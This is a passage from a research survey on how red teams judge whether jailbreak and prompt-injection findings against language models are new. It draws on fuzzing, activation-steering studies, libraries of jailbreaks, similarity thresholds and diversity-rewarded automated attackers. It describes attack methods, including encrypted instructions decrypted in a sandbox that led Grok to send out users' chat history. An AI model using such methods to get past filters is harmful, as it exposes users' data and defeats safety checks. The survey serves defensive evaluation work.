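All of this comes from one program, and Klees and colleagues say it may not hold for others. In December 2018, the survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* still said that no one had directly tested the assumption behind the second shortcut, that similar crashes come from similar bugs. Researchers have kept using fixes as the ground truth. The evaluation of *FuzzerAid* (2022), a tool for grouping crashes, used developers' patches to establish which crashes belonged together.

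An attack instance in red teaming corresponds to a crash in software testing, and a failure mode corresponds to the bug that causes the crash. Two findings belong to the same failure mode if a single minimal fix stops both.

### Repairs to a trained model

This test is much harder to apply to a trained model than to ordinary software, where a programmer can change one line and leave the rest of the program alone. Training a model to refuse one jailbreak changes many of its weights, which may affect other jailbreaks, harmless requests and the model's tone. If a second jailbreak stops working after the training, it may have relied on the same weakness, or the model may now refuse more requests of every kind. The result alone therefore doesn't show that the two jailbreaks share a failure mode.

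The outcome is also less clear-cut. An input either crashes *cxxfilt* or it doesn't, but retraining might lower the success rate of one jailbreak from 60 percent to 5 and of another from 60 to 35. The team has to decide in advance how large a drop counts as a fix. A new filter can also block an attack by recognising a phrase in it without removing the underlying weakness, just as a bug can remain after it stops causing crashes.

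A team can roughly test whether two attacks share a failure mode by making the narrowest change it can to the model, then repeating both attacks many times, along with unrelated attacks and harmless requests. If both attacks now fail and the other results stay about the same, the two probably share a failure mode. Researchers who can edit a model while it runs can make narrower changes than retraining allows.

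### Whether jailbreaks share an internal cause

A language model represents each piece of text in a prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) used these in an experiment close to a same-fix test. They recorded the activations at the end of harmful requests with and without a given type of jailbreak, and averaged the difference over 282 pairs. The resulting "jailbreak vector" captures how that type of jailbreak shifts the model's internal state. They then subtracted the vector while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously worked, including ones of other types.

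Subtracting the vector stopped most of the jailbreaks. On Vicuna 13B, the success rate fell from 100 percent to between 0 and 13 percent, depending on which jailbreak type the vector came from. On Qwen1.5 14B, it was at most 1 percent with every vector. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left success rates of 66 percent on Vicuna and 61 percent on Qwen, so disruption alone explains some of the drop but not most of it. Even the vector from GCG, whose strings are gibberish to people, stopped role-play jailbreaks.

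Ball and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks work by making a request seem less harmful to the model. To test this, they removed the part of each vector that corresponded to harmfulness and repeated the experiment. The average success rate rose from 2 percent with the full vectors to 48 percent on Vicuna 13B, but only from 5 to 7 percent on MPT 7B. They conclude that hiding harmfulness is a central shared cause in almost all the models but not the only one. Their result fits an earlier finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that refusal depends on a single direction in the activations and that removing it is enough to jailbreak a model.

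The experiment has two weaknesses as a same-fix test. First, the repair was not minimal, because it also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Scores fell by at most 2.8 percentage points for Vicuna and MPT but by 16 points for Qwen, the model on which the vectors stopped the most jailbreaks, so some of that success may be due to general damage to the model. Second, Ball and colleagues left out jailbreaks that use Base64 or ROT13, a simple letter-shifting cipher. Such encodings are the standard example of a separate failure mode, so the experiment can't show whether they share a cause with role play.

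Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They collected 10,800 attempts made with 35 attack methods and trained probes, small classifiers that predict from the activations at the end of a prompt whether the attack will succeed. On attack types seen in training, the probes were at least 70 percent accurate on all five models and above 80 percent on three. They then took the most successful attack types and left one out of the training data at a time. On the missing type, average accuracy ranged from 41 percent for a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B to 79 percent for one on Ministral 8B, and on some types the probes did worse than random guessing.

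When Kirch and colleagues pushed the models' activations in the direction that their best probe associated with successful jailbreaks, the models complied with nearly twice as many plain harmful requests, so the probe had picked up something that affects compliance. But probes trained on some attack types often didn't generalize to another. Kirch and colleagues infer that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, though they allow that there may be a common feature their probes can't detect.

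The two results are compatible, because stopping an attack is a different task from predicting whether it will work. A role-play story and a string of gibberish may affect the model in different ways and still depend on the same later step, at which the model fails to refuse. Intervening at that step could then stop both attacks, even if the signs that predict whether one will work don't predict whether the other will.

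The data from Ball and colleagues support this reading. In most of their models, successful jailbreaks made requests seem less harmful, but the size of the effect didn't match the success rate. One persona jailbreak changed Qwen's perception of harm relatively little and still worked 96 percent of the time. A feature shared by most jailbreaks can therefore still be a poor guide to which attempts succeed, which is what a probe has to predict. The studies also had only one model in common, Llama 3.2 3B, and the vectors worked worst on it, leaving an average success rate of 14 percent.

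The number of failure modes depends on where the repair acts. A single repair to the refusal step might fix most known jailbreaks. They would then count as one failure mode, and hardly any later finding would count as new. Separate repairs for each kind of prompt would give more failure modes. A red team that reports a new failure mode should therefore name the repair it has in mind and the known attacks that this repair would not stop.

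### Cryptographic context injection

A case from August 2026 shows how much a finding's novelty can depend on the level at which it is judged. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes "cryptographic context injection", which the security company calls a new attack technique. The attacker supplies encrypted instructions, and the model decrypts them by running code in its sandbox, a closed environment for executing programs. Filters that only read text can't decipher the instructions. According to Adversa AI, the model then treats the decrypted text as output from its own program and scrutinises it less than it would the same text on a web page. When a user asked xAI's chatbot Grok to summarise a page containing the attack, Grok sent the user's chat history to the attacker. On Google's Gemini, the technique produced content that the model normally refuses to write.

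| Level | Closest earlier work | New? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and template | None identified | Probably, but the company withheld the text |
| Technique | Jailbreaks that use ciphers and encodings | Partly |
| Failure mode | Prompt injection in general | Depends on the repair |
| Harm | Data theft through an AI system's code tools | No |

Adversa AI compares its technique with two earlier attacks, CipherChat and CodeChameleon, which disguised requests with ciphers and other reversible transformations. A model could decode those without running a program. It can't do that with strong encryption, so the instructions have to pass through the sandbox. This difference is real, but it may not be why the attack worked. Adversa AI leaves open whether a weaker encoding would also have got past a given system's filters. If Base64 worked on Grok just as often, the encryption would be unnecessary and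 the finding would look more like a new template for an old technique.

Whether an attack reveals a new failure mode depends on what repair would fix it. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) groups the attack with a similar one on Microsoft 365 Copilot from the same week, and attributes the problem to root causes of prompt injection that language models can't solve. Adversa AI recommends tracking where text came from and restricting any action based on fetched or decrypted material. That repair would also stop many older injections, which makes this an old failure mode. A narrower repair might only make the model distrust the output of its own code. It would stop this attack but not plain instructions on a web page, so by that standard the failure mode is separate and perhaps new.

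The harm is the least original part. Adversa AI credits the security researcher Johann Rehberger with demonstrating data theft through code interpreters since 2023.

Whether the attack was new also depended on the audience. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) presented it as a new technique, but xAI had received a report on 3 June, eleven weeks before the 20 August announcement. The attack still worked on Grok the day before the announcement. Adversa AI did not report it to Google, whose disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks.

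The success rate on Gemini fell sharply between June and August, and Adversa AI can't say whether Google changed its filters, its model or both. Klees and colleagues could trace almost every crash that disappeared to a particular change in the code. Nobody outside Google can do that for Gemini, so outsiders can't tell from the drop which older attacks, if any, share the weakness.

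## Matching findings against known techniques

Few red teams can repair a model after every finding to see which older attacks stop working, so most compare each finding with a library of known attacks instead. The steps range from building the library to having people settle doubtful cases, and the choices made at each step affect how many findings count as new.

### Building a dated library

A reference library needs the text of each attack, its source and the date it became known. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a dated collection to test software that detects jailbreaks. They drew on JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreaks. From 188 archived snapshots of the site, taken between February and December 2023, they recovered 76 jailbreaks that could be combined with any harmful request. They also used JailbreakHub, a research collection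 gathered from forums such as Reddit and Discord.

After removing duplicates from JailbreakHub, Piet and colleagues had 2,674 prompts marked as jailbreaks, but only 938 of them, about 35 percent, were reusable jailbreaks. The rest included stories written for a single purpose, harmful requests with no jailbreak attached, harmless prompts and instructions for users. A team that loaded the raw collection into its library would be comparing its findings with many entries that aren't attack techniques.

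A novelty library should record the earliest known date for each jailbreak. Piet and colleagues dated each JailbreakChat entry to the day its votes peaked, because they wanted to model which jailbreaks people were using. That date is too late for judging novelty, since a tester who copied a jailbreak between its first posting and its peak would get credit for a discovery. Piet and colleagues also compared the first 150 characters of each JailbreakHub prompt with the 76 JailbreakChat entries, and dropped 18 prompts that matched an entry but were dated before its peak. A novelty library should keep those earlier dates. It also needs a better match than the first 150 characters, because a copy with a new opening sentence would be missed.

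The library should cover more than published papers, because most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested did not appear in them. Ordinary chat logs also contain attacks, and Piet and colleagues found 54 more jailbreaks while searching a public set of chatbot conversations for harmless prompts.

### Separating the technique from the request

Suppose two testers use the same bank clerk role play, one to get a phishing email and the other to get malware. Their prompts differ wherever the request appears. A third tester asks for the same phishing email in a cipher. Depending on how the software compares prompts, the third prompt may look more similar to the first than the second does, even though it uses a different technique. A team has to remove the request from each prompt before comparing techniques.

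Piet and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to separate each jailbreak template from the harmful request inside it. They asked it for the prompt with a placeholder in place of the request, and separately for the request itself, so that one answer could make up for a mistake in the other. To test this step, they combined known jailbreaks with known harmful requests, so they knew the correct split in advance. GPT-4o-mini separated 95 percent correctly and the larger GPT-4o 98 percent. They chose the smaller model because it was faster and cheaper. When the model failed, it either refused the task or left part of the request in the template, though such a template was often still usable.

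Real findings can be harder to split into a template and a request. Piet and colleagues had trouble with attacks that contain nonsense text, such as the strings that GCG produces. Splitting is also hard when the attacker puts the whole request into a cipher, because the technique is the encoding itself and there may be no surrounding template to extract.

*Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) instead takes the difference in meaning between the bare request and the full prompt, an idea adapted from the activation differences that Ball and colleagues studied. It finds that this difference groups attacks by method. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) pairs one goal with several framings, and one framing with several goals, to separate goal from framing inside the model. Subtraction suits red teams well because they already know the bare request, which is the goal they started from.

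### Cosine similarity and the threshold

Comparing characters catches copies but misses paraphrases. For those, teams use an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two such lists, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. This is divided by the product of the lists' lengths, so only their directions affect the result. The result is 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3). It is 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point the same way, and 0 for lists at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same.

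To check a finding *x* against a library *L*, the team looks for the closest entry:

$$s(x) = \max_{y\in L}\,\cos(x,y)$$

If *s*(*x*) is below a threshold *t*, the finding counts as new. Suppose a team has ten findings, and their closest matches in the library score 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.83, 0.79, 0.74, 0.68 and 0.55. (The numbers are invented.)

| Threshold *t* | Rediscoveries | "New" findings |
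|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.85 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 9 | 1 |

The same ten findings can yield anywhere from one to nine discoveries depending on the threshold, so a count of new findings means little unless the threshold is reported with it. The count also depends on the library. Adding an entry can raise *s*(*x*) or leave it unchanged but never lower it, so for the same findings and threshold, a team with a smaller library will report at least as many new findings as a team that adds entries to that library.

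No threshold is right for every purpose, because embedding models spread their scores differently. A sensible way to choose one is to collect pairs of attacks that people have judged to be the same technique or different ones, and see which threshold best separates the two groups. The team can then report how often that threshold labels matching pairs as different and how often it labels different techniques as the same.

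*ASTRA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides an example of this sensitivity. ASTRA is an automated attacker that writes down a reusable strategy after each attempt, and it had collected 134 strategies that it classed as effective. Liu and colleagues removed near-duplicates at three thresholds. All 134 strategies remained at 0.95, 123 remained at 0.90 (8.2 percent fewer), and 99 remained at 0.85 (26.1 percent fewer). They conclude that the vast majority of the strategies are unique, which is a fair description of the result at 0.90 but somewhat overstates the result at 0.85.

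These figures measure repetition within ASTRA's own library. They don't show whether its strategies are new, because the library started empty and the analysis didn't compare them with published ones. The paper's example of an effective strategy is to present the request as fiction, which is one of the oldest jailbreak techniques. The paper also doesn't specify which embeddings the duplicate check used. ASTRA files each strategy under an embedding of the harmful question that produced it, and the check may have used those or new ones made from the strategy descriptions. If it used the question embeddings, it measured how similar the questions were rather than the strategies.

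### Clustering tactics from user conversations

A team with thousands of findings can cluster them, grouping similar ones and counting the groups. In an early large example, Jiang, Rao and colleagues searched two public collections of conversations between people and chatbots for jailbreak tactics (*WildTeaming at Scale*, 2024). Nobody had asked these users to attack anything.

The team started with conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful response from a model with light safety training. The researchers read about 200 of these and defined 35 "seed" tactics. For each prompt, GPT-4 then wrote out the underlying request in plain form and listed the tactics that turned this request into the full prompt. It could choose from the seed tactics or name a new one, which it had to define.

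GPT-4 produced 105,438 tactic labels, about six per prompt. To merge the repeats, the researchers clustered the labels by their definitions rather than their names, because GPT-4 sometimes gave the same tactic very different names. A similarity threshold of 0.75 produced 5,688 clusters, which the paper's abstract describes as clusters of novel tactics.

That number is much too high to be a count of new techniques in the sense used here. The researchers ran the same procedure on 400 prompts from PAIR, a single automated attack method, and got 162 clusters. The seed list also includes asking politely, which is hardly an attack technique. GPT-4 judged novelty against the 35 seeds, which came from the same conversations, so a tactic could count as new even if researchers had published it a year earlier. The paper reports far more clusters from user conversations than from published jailbreak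 collections. But a novelty claim would need the number of clusters the sources share, which the paper doesn't report.

The two collections of conversations allow a rough check. Clustered separately, one produced 2,526 clusters and the other 3,903. Together they produced 5,688, only 741 fewer than the sum, so the overlap was small. Given the result for PAIR, the likelier explanation is that the clusters were so fine that the same technique was often split across several, though users of the two services may have invented different tactics.

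Mining user conversations turned up some tactics that Jiang and colleagues could not find systematically documented, such as hiding the harm in humour or putting a content warning in front of it. This was a good way to find candidates for a library of attack tactics, but someone still had to check which of them were already known.

### Labelling against a taxonomy

Clusters have no names, and two teams will group findings differently. A taxonomy, a fixed list of technique classes, makes results easier to compare. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues presented one in *Guarding the Guardrails* at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). It has three levels, and the top level has seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation.

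They built it partly from published taxonomies and partly from a contest. In two-hour sessions, 48 master's students in Rome attacked Minerva, a small Italian language model, mostly in Italian. This produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded, and the researchers labelled the techniques in each by hand.

They then tested whether the taxonomy helped GPT-5 to recognise attacks. They used 91 successful attack conversations, leaving out attacks on the model's hidden instructions because they considered malicious intent subjective in those cases. GPT-5 read the user's messages and had to name a jailbreak technique or answer "benign". Without the taxonomy, it recognised 60 of the 91 as jailbreak attempts (65.9 percent). With the taxonomy in its instructions, it recognised 71 (78.0 percent), catching 13 that it had missed before and missing 2 that it had caught. If the taxonomy made no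 difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But the test included no harmless conversations, so it can't rule out that the taxonomy simply made GPT-5 more likely to label any conversation a jailbreak attempt.

Naming the technique was much harder. GPT-5's average recall, the share of the hand-assigned labels that it also gave, was 0.22 for the seven families without the taxonomy and 0.26 with it. At the second level, recall rose from 0.14 to 0.20 with the taxonomy. Some of the gap between GPT-5 and the annotators may come from the human labels, since the paper gives no figure for annotator agreement. GPT-5 also dates from 2025, so later models may do better. Still, on this evidence, a team shouldn't let a model decide by itself which known technique a finding belongs to.

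When GPT-5 worked without the taxonomy, it described techniques in its own words, and the researchers scored each description by mapping it to the closest class. That was reasonable for comparing the two conditions, but it would be a mistake in a search for new attacks, because even an attack no one has seen before has a closest class. A team that uses a closed taxonomy this way will find nothing new, however inventive its testers are.

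While labelling, Giarrusso and colleagues found that their seven families did not fit every conversation. In 51 conversations, students had pasted in trigger strings that earlier researchers had found by automated search. The team put these conversations in a separate class, "Automatic Attacks", which had the highest success rate of all, 23.5 percent. Spreading them over the seven families would have hidden this result.

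### When the library falls behind

An incomplete library causes the opposite error, making old attacks look new. A library can be incomplete from the start or become outdated as attackers publish more. Some automated systems have this problem by design. *ATTCK-R*, for example, counts a tactic as new if it differs enough from the entries in the system's own list, even if others have already published it.

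Piet and colleagues measured how a jailbreak detector's performance changes when its training data stops at a fixed date. Their full dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from 2023, ordered by date. They trained a detector on the first month and ran it on the following nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 percent at first to 5.5 percent nine months later.

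Retraining solved most of this, even without human help. Each week the detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers added these labels to its training data as if they were correct. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent of harmless prompts, a detector that was never retrained caught 95.8 percent of jailbreaks over the whole period. The self-trained one caught 99.7 percent, the same as a detector retrained on human labels. Self-training did need enough human labels at the start. With only one week of these, and a false alarm rate of 0.3 percent, it caught 97.3 percent of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8 percent with continued human labelling.

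Self-training only works if the detector labels most new prompts correctly, so most of the later jailbreaks must have resembled earlier ones. This suggests that much of what appeared during 2023 was new wording for familiar techniques. But the dataset exaggerates this resemblance. About 3,000 of its jailbreaks are repeated draws from the 76 JailbreakChat entries, weighted by votes and combined with different requests, so the popular ones appear many times. The dataset also excludes multi-turn conversations and attacks built for a single request, which may change faster.

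The detector missed most successful attacks from two automated methods that do not appear in the dataset. Piet and colleagues generated 1,200 prompts with GCG and 1,600 with AutoDAN. Of the prompts that drew a harmful response, the self-trained detector caught 14 percent of those from GCG and 10 percent of those from AutoDAN.

For such cases they built a second tool, which they call active monitoring. It ignores what a prompt looks like and tests what it does:

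1. The tool picks out prompts that drew a harmful response.
2. It separates the template from the request, as described above.
3. It puts ten other harmful requests into the template, each for a different type of harm, and sends them to a small model.
4. If the responses cover at least five types of harm, it reports a jailbreak.

Counting types of harm guards against errors in separating the template from the original request. If part of the request is still in the template, the model may keep answering it, and all ten responses will then show the same type of harm. The tool caught 79 percent of the harmful GCG prompts and 51 percent of the AutoDAN ones. On the 2023 jailbreaks, it performed worse than the detector, catching 95.9 percent of those that had produced a harmful response and falsely flagging 1 percent of harmless prompts.

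Active monitoring reports any jailbreak that works, so it can't distinguish new attacks from old ones. Combined with a detector trained on known attacks, it gives analysts a shortlist of working jailbreaks that the detector misses. GCG would have been on that list, even though it had been public since 2023 and an analyst with a better library of known attacks would have recognised it at once.

### Twelve novel findings out of 47

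*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and describes 12 as novel. Its system found the vulnerabilities by using a language model to vary a set of seed prompts and keeping variants that exposed a weakness or differed from the rest.

The paper describes novelty in two ways. In its scoring method, experts rate each vulnerability from 1 to 10 on how undocumented or uncommon it is compared with existing benchmarks and public reports. In its experimental set-up, novelty is distance from the seeds and from public benchmark patterns. The two measures can give different results. For example, a strangely worded role play might be far from every seed but still get a low score from an expert who recognised the technique. Either measure needs a cut-off to produce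 a count of 12, and the paper doesn't give one.

| What a reader needs to check the 12 | What the paper provides |
|---|---|
| Each finding, described by general type, with its closest known match | Three case studies, not identified as belonging to the 12 |
| The library and its date | The names of some benchmarks, but no list of seeds |
| The level at which a finding is new | "Attack patterns" in one place, "failure mode" in another |
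| The measure and its cut-off | Two measures, no cut-off |
| Agreement between the experts | A statement that the team measured it, but no figure |

The researchers withheld their attack templates for safety, which is reasonable. Readers could still check most of the claim, starting from a one-sentence description of each finding's technique and the name of the most similar known one. For example, the prompts in the data theft case study appeal to authority and to harmless research purposes, and Giarrusso and colleagues have classes for both. If that case is among the 12, its technique is probably not new, though the case might be new in some other respect.

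In the paper's test without the rule that keeps prompts different from one another, the system found 39 vulnerabilities, 6 of them novel. With the rule, it found 47, 12 of them novel. The share of novel findings therefore rose only from 15 to 26 percent, and with samples this small, a gap of that size could easily be chance. If the paper measured novelty by distance from the seeds, the increase is also partly a result of the method, because a rule that pushes prompts apart will tend to push some of them away from the seeds.

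### Checking the labels

Similarity scores and model labels can sort the clear cases. In the invented list of ten findings, a team might count the three that score 0.90 or above as rediscoveries and have people review the other seven, since a low score may mean only that someone described an old technique in unusual words.

Those people should work in pairs and blind. Each labels the finding without seeing the other's answer, and neither knows which tester or tool produced it, because a team that has spent months on an automated attacker will be tempted to see novelty in its output. Simple agreement between the two is a poor measure of reliability when new findings are rare. If both labellers called a random 10 percent of findings new, they would still agree 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

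$$\text{kappa} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two labellers who agree on 90 percent of such findings have a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, because they would be expected to agree on 82 percent by chance.

The labellers also need a class called "unknown", so that they don't have to choose the nearest old technique. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a similar option in its instructions, and *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) instructs a model to label a manipulation pattern "Novel" only if it can't reasonably be matched to a known one. "Unknown" is a better label than "Novel", because a finding can fall outside the list for reasons such as a garbled prompt or a gap in the list. The team should search the literature for each unknown finding before announcing it as new.

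A team can test whether its labellers use this class properly by hiding a technique from them. For example, it can remove every role-play attack from the library and the taxonomy, then mix some role-play attacks into the findings. The share that labellers assign to some other technique estimates how often the procedure forces new attacks into old classes. Human labellers already know about role play, so testing them requires a more obscure technique.

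Planted known attacks test for the opposite error. The team takes attacks whose originals are in the library, rewords them, and mixes them in with the real findings. Any that come back as "new" are mistakes. Suppose this happens to a share *f* of them, and that the labellers never overlook a finding that really is new. If they call *k* of *N* findings new, the real number is about

$$n = \frac{k - fN}{1 - f}$$

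If 12 of 47 findings are labeled novel, but the matching process mislabels 10 percent of known techniques as novel, about 8 of the 12 would really be new. At an error rate of 20 percent, about 3 would be new, and at 26 percent, none would. Planting 30 known attacks and correctly labeling all of them as rediscoveries would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the error rate is below about 10 percent.

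## Why varied attacks are not necessarily new

Blind labelling by pairs of people is slow, and an automated red team can produce thousands of attacks. Most research on automated attackers therefore reports diversity, meaning how much the findings of one exercise differ from each other. Software can calculate diversity without comparing the attacks to a reference library. Some researchers call this "novelty", but a highly varied set can consist entirely of attacks published years ago.

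### Three measures of variety

Self-BLEU measures shared wording. Researchers designed the original BLEU score to compare machine translations with human ones, by checking how many short runs of words in one text also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses a system's own other outputs as the references. For a set *X* of |*X*| attacks,

$$\text{word diversity} = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\text{SelfBLEU}(x)$$

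Here is a simplified example that counts only pairs of neighbouring words. Suppose an attacker produces three openings:

- "write a story about a bank clerk"
- "write a story about a retired hacker"
- "tell me a tale of somebody who worked as a cashier"

The first two openings have six word pairs each and share four, so each scores 0.67. The third shares no pair with either and scores 0. The average is 0.44, so the word diversity is 0.56. Most of that diversity comes from the third opening, although it is nearly a paraphrase of the first.

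Embedding diversity is meant to solve this problem. It uses the cosine similarity from the previous section, but compares the attacks with each other instead of with a library. For *n* attacks with embeddings *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, it is 1 minus the average over all pairs:

$$\text{embedding diversity} = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(a_i,a_j)$$

Three attacks with embeddings (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0) have pairwise similarities of 0.96, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.79, so the diversity is 0.21.

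To measure grid coverage, a team lists categories, such as three risks and four attack styles, and makes a grid with a cell for each combination. It then places each successful attack in the matching cell. Coverage is the share of cells with at least one attack, so attacks in nine of the twelve cells give 75 percent. Adding a hundred more attacks to a filled cell would not change the figure.

### How variety became a training reward

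In 2022, Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, to train a language model to attack other models. Such an attacker tends to find a few prompts that work and repeat them, because it gets no extra reward for trying others.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, published in February of that year, turned the two text measures into rewards. For each new prompt *x*, they added these terms to the reward for a toxic response:

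$$B_{\text{words}}(x) = -\sum_{n}\text{SelfBLEU}_X(x,n) \qquad B_{\text{meaning}}(x) = -\sum_{x'\in X}\cos(x,x')$$

In these formulas, *X* contains every prompt the attacker has produced so far in training, *n* is the length of the word runs, and the cosine is between the embeddings of the two prompts. A prompt earns less reward if it resembles earlier ones, so the attacker has to keep producing different prompts. The full reward also includes a bonus for randomness and a penalty for drifting too far from natural language.

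The team compared this attacker with plain reinforcement learning, a version that rewarded varied responses from the target, and simple prompting. When the target was GPT-2 completing film reviews, the curiosity-driven attacker drew toxic responses about as often as the other trained attackers, and its prompts were more varied by both measures. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it also succeeded more often. Making an attacker more random by raising the temperature to 2.0 increased diversity, but not as much as the curiosity rewards did.

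In the paper's samples of attacks on the model Dolly, eight of the nine prompts from plain reinforcement learning asked for the difference between a man and some other group. The curiosity-driven prompts were clearly more varied, but five of the nine were about sex. Hong and colleagues also found 196 prompts that drew responses classed as toxic from Llama 2 7B Chat. In one of these responses, the model wrongly stated that college football was not "a valid or safe sport", which is strange but hardly a safety failure. *DiveR-CT* (May 2024), a follow-up, reports that rewards based on past prompts encourage diversity at first but lose their effect as training continues.

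Also in February 2024, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, built the search around a grid of ten risks and ten attack styles. Their method adapts an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution found so far for each cell:

1. The program picks a stored prompt at random, and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current attack is weak.
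2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk, and then its style.
3. The program discards the rewrite if its wording is too close to the original.
4. It sends the rewrite to the target. A judge model compares the response with the one from the prompt already in the cell, and the program keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful response.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92 percent of the 100 stored prompts worked on two Llama models and 98 percent on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Rainbow Teaming beat a version that wrote each prompt from scratch and another that only rewrote prompts within their own cell, so adapting an attack from one cell to another seems to help. Samvelyan and colleagues also compared it with PAIR, the attack that keeps revising a prompt, on 100 harmful requests. When both methods used the same model to write prompts, Rainbow Teaming got answers to 41 of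 the requests and PAIR to 11, by one judge's count. Rainbow Teaming's prompts were also less repetitive, with a self-BLEU of 0.51 against 0.74 for PAIR.

OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, December 2024) split the task in two. A language model first generated a long list of attack goals, each with its own test of success. The researchers then trained an attacker to make several attempts at each goal, with a reward for making each attempt different from the previous ones.

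They wanted to reward differences in style, so they removed the part of each embedding that corresponds to the goal. Suppose the first number in an embedding records the goal and the other two record the style. Two attacks with the same goal and different styles might be (4, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.64. Without the first number they are (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the similarity is 0. The reward for attempt *T* is

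$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\cos\left(\text{style}(p_t),\text{style}(p_T)\right)$$

where *p*ₜ is the prompt from attempt *t*. This formula takes the closest earlier attempt rather than the average, so the attacker can't make up for one near-copy by being far from everything else.

Against GPT-4 Turbo, Beutel and colleagues compared six ways of generating jailbreaks:

| Method | Embedding diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
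|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Generated goals, single attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Generated goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, with the style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The untrained attacker was the most varied but almost never succeeded, which is a good reason not to read a diversity score by itself. Among the trained attackers, the one rewarded for style diversity scored highest on it, as expected, since the measure was also the training target. Results varied a lot between training runs, especially for the curiosity rewards, whose success rate has a margin of ±42 points.

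The success rates come from OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags harmful text of any kind. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the response fulfilled the specific goal, the multi-attempt attackers succeeded only 3 percent of the time. The attackers had often ignored their assigned goals and written whatever triggered the filter. Much of the variety in the list of goals therefore did not carry over to the attacks.

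### Twenty known techniques and twenty versions of an unknown one

All three methods reward an attacker for writing prompts that differ from its other prompts. Hong and colleagues measure novelty only against what the attacker wrote earlier in training, so even a known technique like role-play earns a high novelty reward the first time the attacker uses it.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between variety and novelty. Set A contains one attack for each of twenty published techniques, while set B contains twenty versions of one undocumented technique. The average similarity between attacks is 0.2 in set A and 0.9 in set B.

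| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding diversity | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Coverage of a grid with the twenty published techniques | 20 of 20 | At least 1 of 20, all mislabelled |
| Techniques missing from the reference library | 0 | 1 |

Set A scores higher on both measures of variety. But if the developer already runs the twenty published techniques as a regression suite, set A adds nothing to the developer's list of known weaknesses, while set B adds a technique that no existing test covers. The similarity of set B's attacks is also useful, because twenty working versions suggest that the first success wasn't a fluke.

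Novelty and diversity also change for different reasons. If someone publishes the technique used in set B, the set's novelty against an updated library falls to zero, while its diversity stays at 0.1.

The ten attack styles in Rainbow Teaming are close to a real set A, because they include role play, misspellings and false claims of authority. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to refuse 1,200 of the method's prompts, which cut the success rate on 300 others from 92 percent to 0.3 percent. When they reran the search on the retrained model, 39 percent of the prompts in the new grid worked. These attacks were worth finding because they got past the new training, but the search had still aimed each of them at one of the same ten styles.

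### Differences in strategy that the measures miss

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* that, even as measures of variety, word overlap and embedding distance may not capture meaningful differences in attack strategy.

Beutel and colleagues had already seen this in two of their own attacks, which used the same trick of asking for satirical opinion pieces, but about different groups of victims. They also found that attacks from the curiosity-driven baseline looked "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite seemingly high diversity scores. Attackers could raise their scores by padding prompts with arbitrary text, so Beutel and colleagues added a penalty for length. More recently, *CoFiBreak* (2026) reported that embedding distance mixes up the attacker's intent with the method of attack. Removing the goal is supposed to fix this problem.

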